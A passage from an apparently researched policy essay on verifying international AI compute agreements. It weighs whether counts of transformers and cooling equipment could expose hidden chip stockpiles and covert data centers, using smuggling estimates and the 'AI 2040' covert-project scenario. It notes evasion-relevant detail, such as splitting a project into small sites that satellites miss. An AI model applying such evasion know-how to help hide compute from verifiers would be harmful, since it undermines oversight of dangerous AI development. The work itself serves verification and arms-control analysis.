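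A state would usually have equipment to spare. The large transformers for a site cost less than 1% as much as its chips, so a state could buy twice as many as it needs, as a precaution, at little extra cost. It could also take equipment from an idle data center or a utility's reserve.

Chips are easier to control at the source as well. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML sells the most advanced lithography machines. By contrast, hundreds of companies make unit transformers. China can build all the transformers it wants but is short of chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

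Ordinary computers are a poor substitute. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says the largest successful training run on scattered machines reached about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and even that run used AI chips. It cites an estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world.

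A stockpile of transformers therefore threatens an agreement only if its owner also has chips that the verifier's tracking has missed. Even then, limits on the equipment will seldom constrain the site, because a state can easily hold a surplus. An equipment count is mainly useful as a clue that the chip records are wrong.

### When the chip records fail

The chip records may well be incomplete. Chinese companies bought chips and memory early when they expected export controls, and a state could do the same before an AI agreement. Smuggling has already put many chips outside the official record. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's computing power. Indictments and press investigations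 account for nearly 300,000 of those 660,000, and the rest is Epoch AI's allowance for cases nobody has uncovered.

The owners of these chips had to hide the purchase from American officials but may be running them in ordinary commercial data centers. A verifier who relied on the makers' sales records would not find the chips under the right owner, or perhaps in the right country.

There is also no reliable total to check against. Epoch AI's median implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million from demand. That is close to a separate estimate from supply, though its author admits that both could be wrong in ways that happen to match. The Chinese industry ministry's figure for June 2025 implies only about 800,000. The estimates may cover different dates and kinds of chip, but they differ by more than the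 capacity of any plausible hidden site.

Equipment records could help reveal such a site if they fail for different reasons than chip records. Suppose chip tracking would miss a hidden site 20% of the time and equipment records would miss it 70% of the time. If the failures were unrelated, both would miss it only 14% of the time, so even a weak second check would cut the chance of missing the site by almost a third. If one government had falsified both sets of records, the second check would barely reduce that chance.

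A national equipment total would also be weak evidence. The smuggled chips needed about 1 GW of power equipment at the median, which is within the margin of error of an equipment balance, so only records of individual units could have helped.

### The covert project in AI 2040

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes the most detailed public estimate of what a cheating state could hide. The group calls the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones and move them all to data centers that both can audit. The plan assumes that each side will cheat if it can.

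Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports an estimate from the scenario's supplement on covert projects that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. They would find most of them in giant data centers that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. This account doesn't mention transformers or cooling equipment. Its author, Scott Alexander, wrote parts of the scenario, so he is not an independent judge of it. The figures may also have changed, since Timewell notes in a company column that the AI Futures Project was still revising the supplements in late September.

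The covert project in the scenario has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, which is 0.25% of the roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029 and 1.5% of a national stock of about 33 million. With so little computing power, it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up their own improvement and could give their owner a decisive advantage.

The equipment such a project would need depends on the age of its chips. Half a million H100s would draw about 780 MW, five times as much as the worked example. The best chips of 2029 would deliver the same computing power on 100 to 160 MW if efficiency rises 1.3- to 1.4-fold a year. Most chips hidden before an agreement would be older than that, so the project's power draw would probably fall between these figures. Even a single 100 MW site would be ten times Koopmanschap and Barten's boundary, and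 the scenario treats its discovery by other countries as likely but not certain.

The 98.5% is the most doubtful number. Rodriguez and Cox, in notes on a podcast episode about the plan, say that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centers that countries could declare. But a suspicious rival might not find everything a country could declare. If about a million of 20.2 million chips stayed unaccounted for, as Koopmanschap and Barten suggest, the missing share would be 5%. In a national stock of 33 million H100-equivalents, that would be 1.65 million, more than three times what the scenario assumes. Governments would have better records than Epoch AI, so the missing share may well be below 5%, but the smuggling estimates are a reason not to rely on 1.5%.

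The ten-year estimate also assumes that computing power remains the main constraint. A reader replying to the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to build a dangerous AI on modest hardware. The plan includes measures to slow such research, but if they failed, 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents would matter much sooner, and so would sites too small to find.

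### Where a count of old equipment would help

A count would add little for very large or very small single sites. The largest would probably show up in images and power records anyway, although an unexplained 100 MVA transformer would give analysts a reason to look for a new substation before construction began. A lone site with 1,000 H100s needs only one unit transformer, which would not stand out in any practical declaration.

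The count of stored equipment would add most for sites of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, where Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined owner might escape the other methods. Even the smallest site needs about 22 MVA of unit transformers, and many would need 3,700 tons of cooling. Both amounts are above the suggested reporting thresholds. A count by owner would also help detect a project spread over 20 sites of 5,000 H100s, each drawing about 8 MW, which is too little for satellites to detect reliably.

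If the suspected state imports both its chips and its transformers, there are records of both abroad, so counting its transformers is only an easy cross-check.

A count of power transformers would be especially useful to other governments checking on the United States. American companies design most of the world's AI chips and hold the sales records, which a Chinese verifier might distrust, although TSMC's production records in Taiwan would offer some reassurance. But the United States imports most of its power transformers, and Washington can't alter the exporters' records. The country also has most of the world's AI computing power, so a small percentage error in its chip count could hide more computing power than the same percentage error anywhere else.

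Foreign verifiers most need a second source of evidence in China, because sales records don't include smuggled chips and Huawei's output is under Chinese control. It would also be hardest to get there, because the government would supply the transformer figures too. Unless serial numbers on exported units provided some outside evidence, a count of transformers in China would mostly repeat what the government had chosen to declare.
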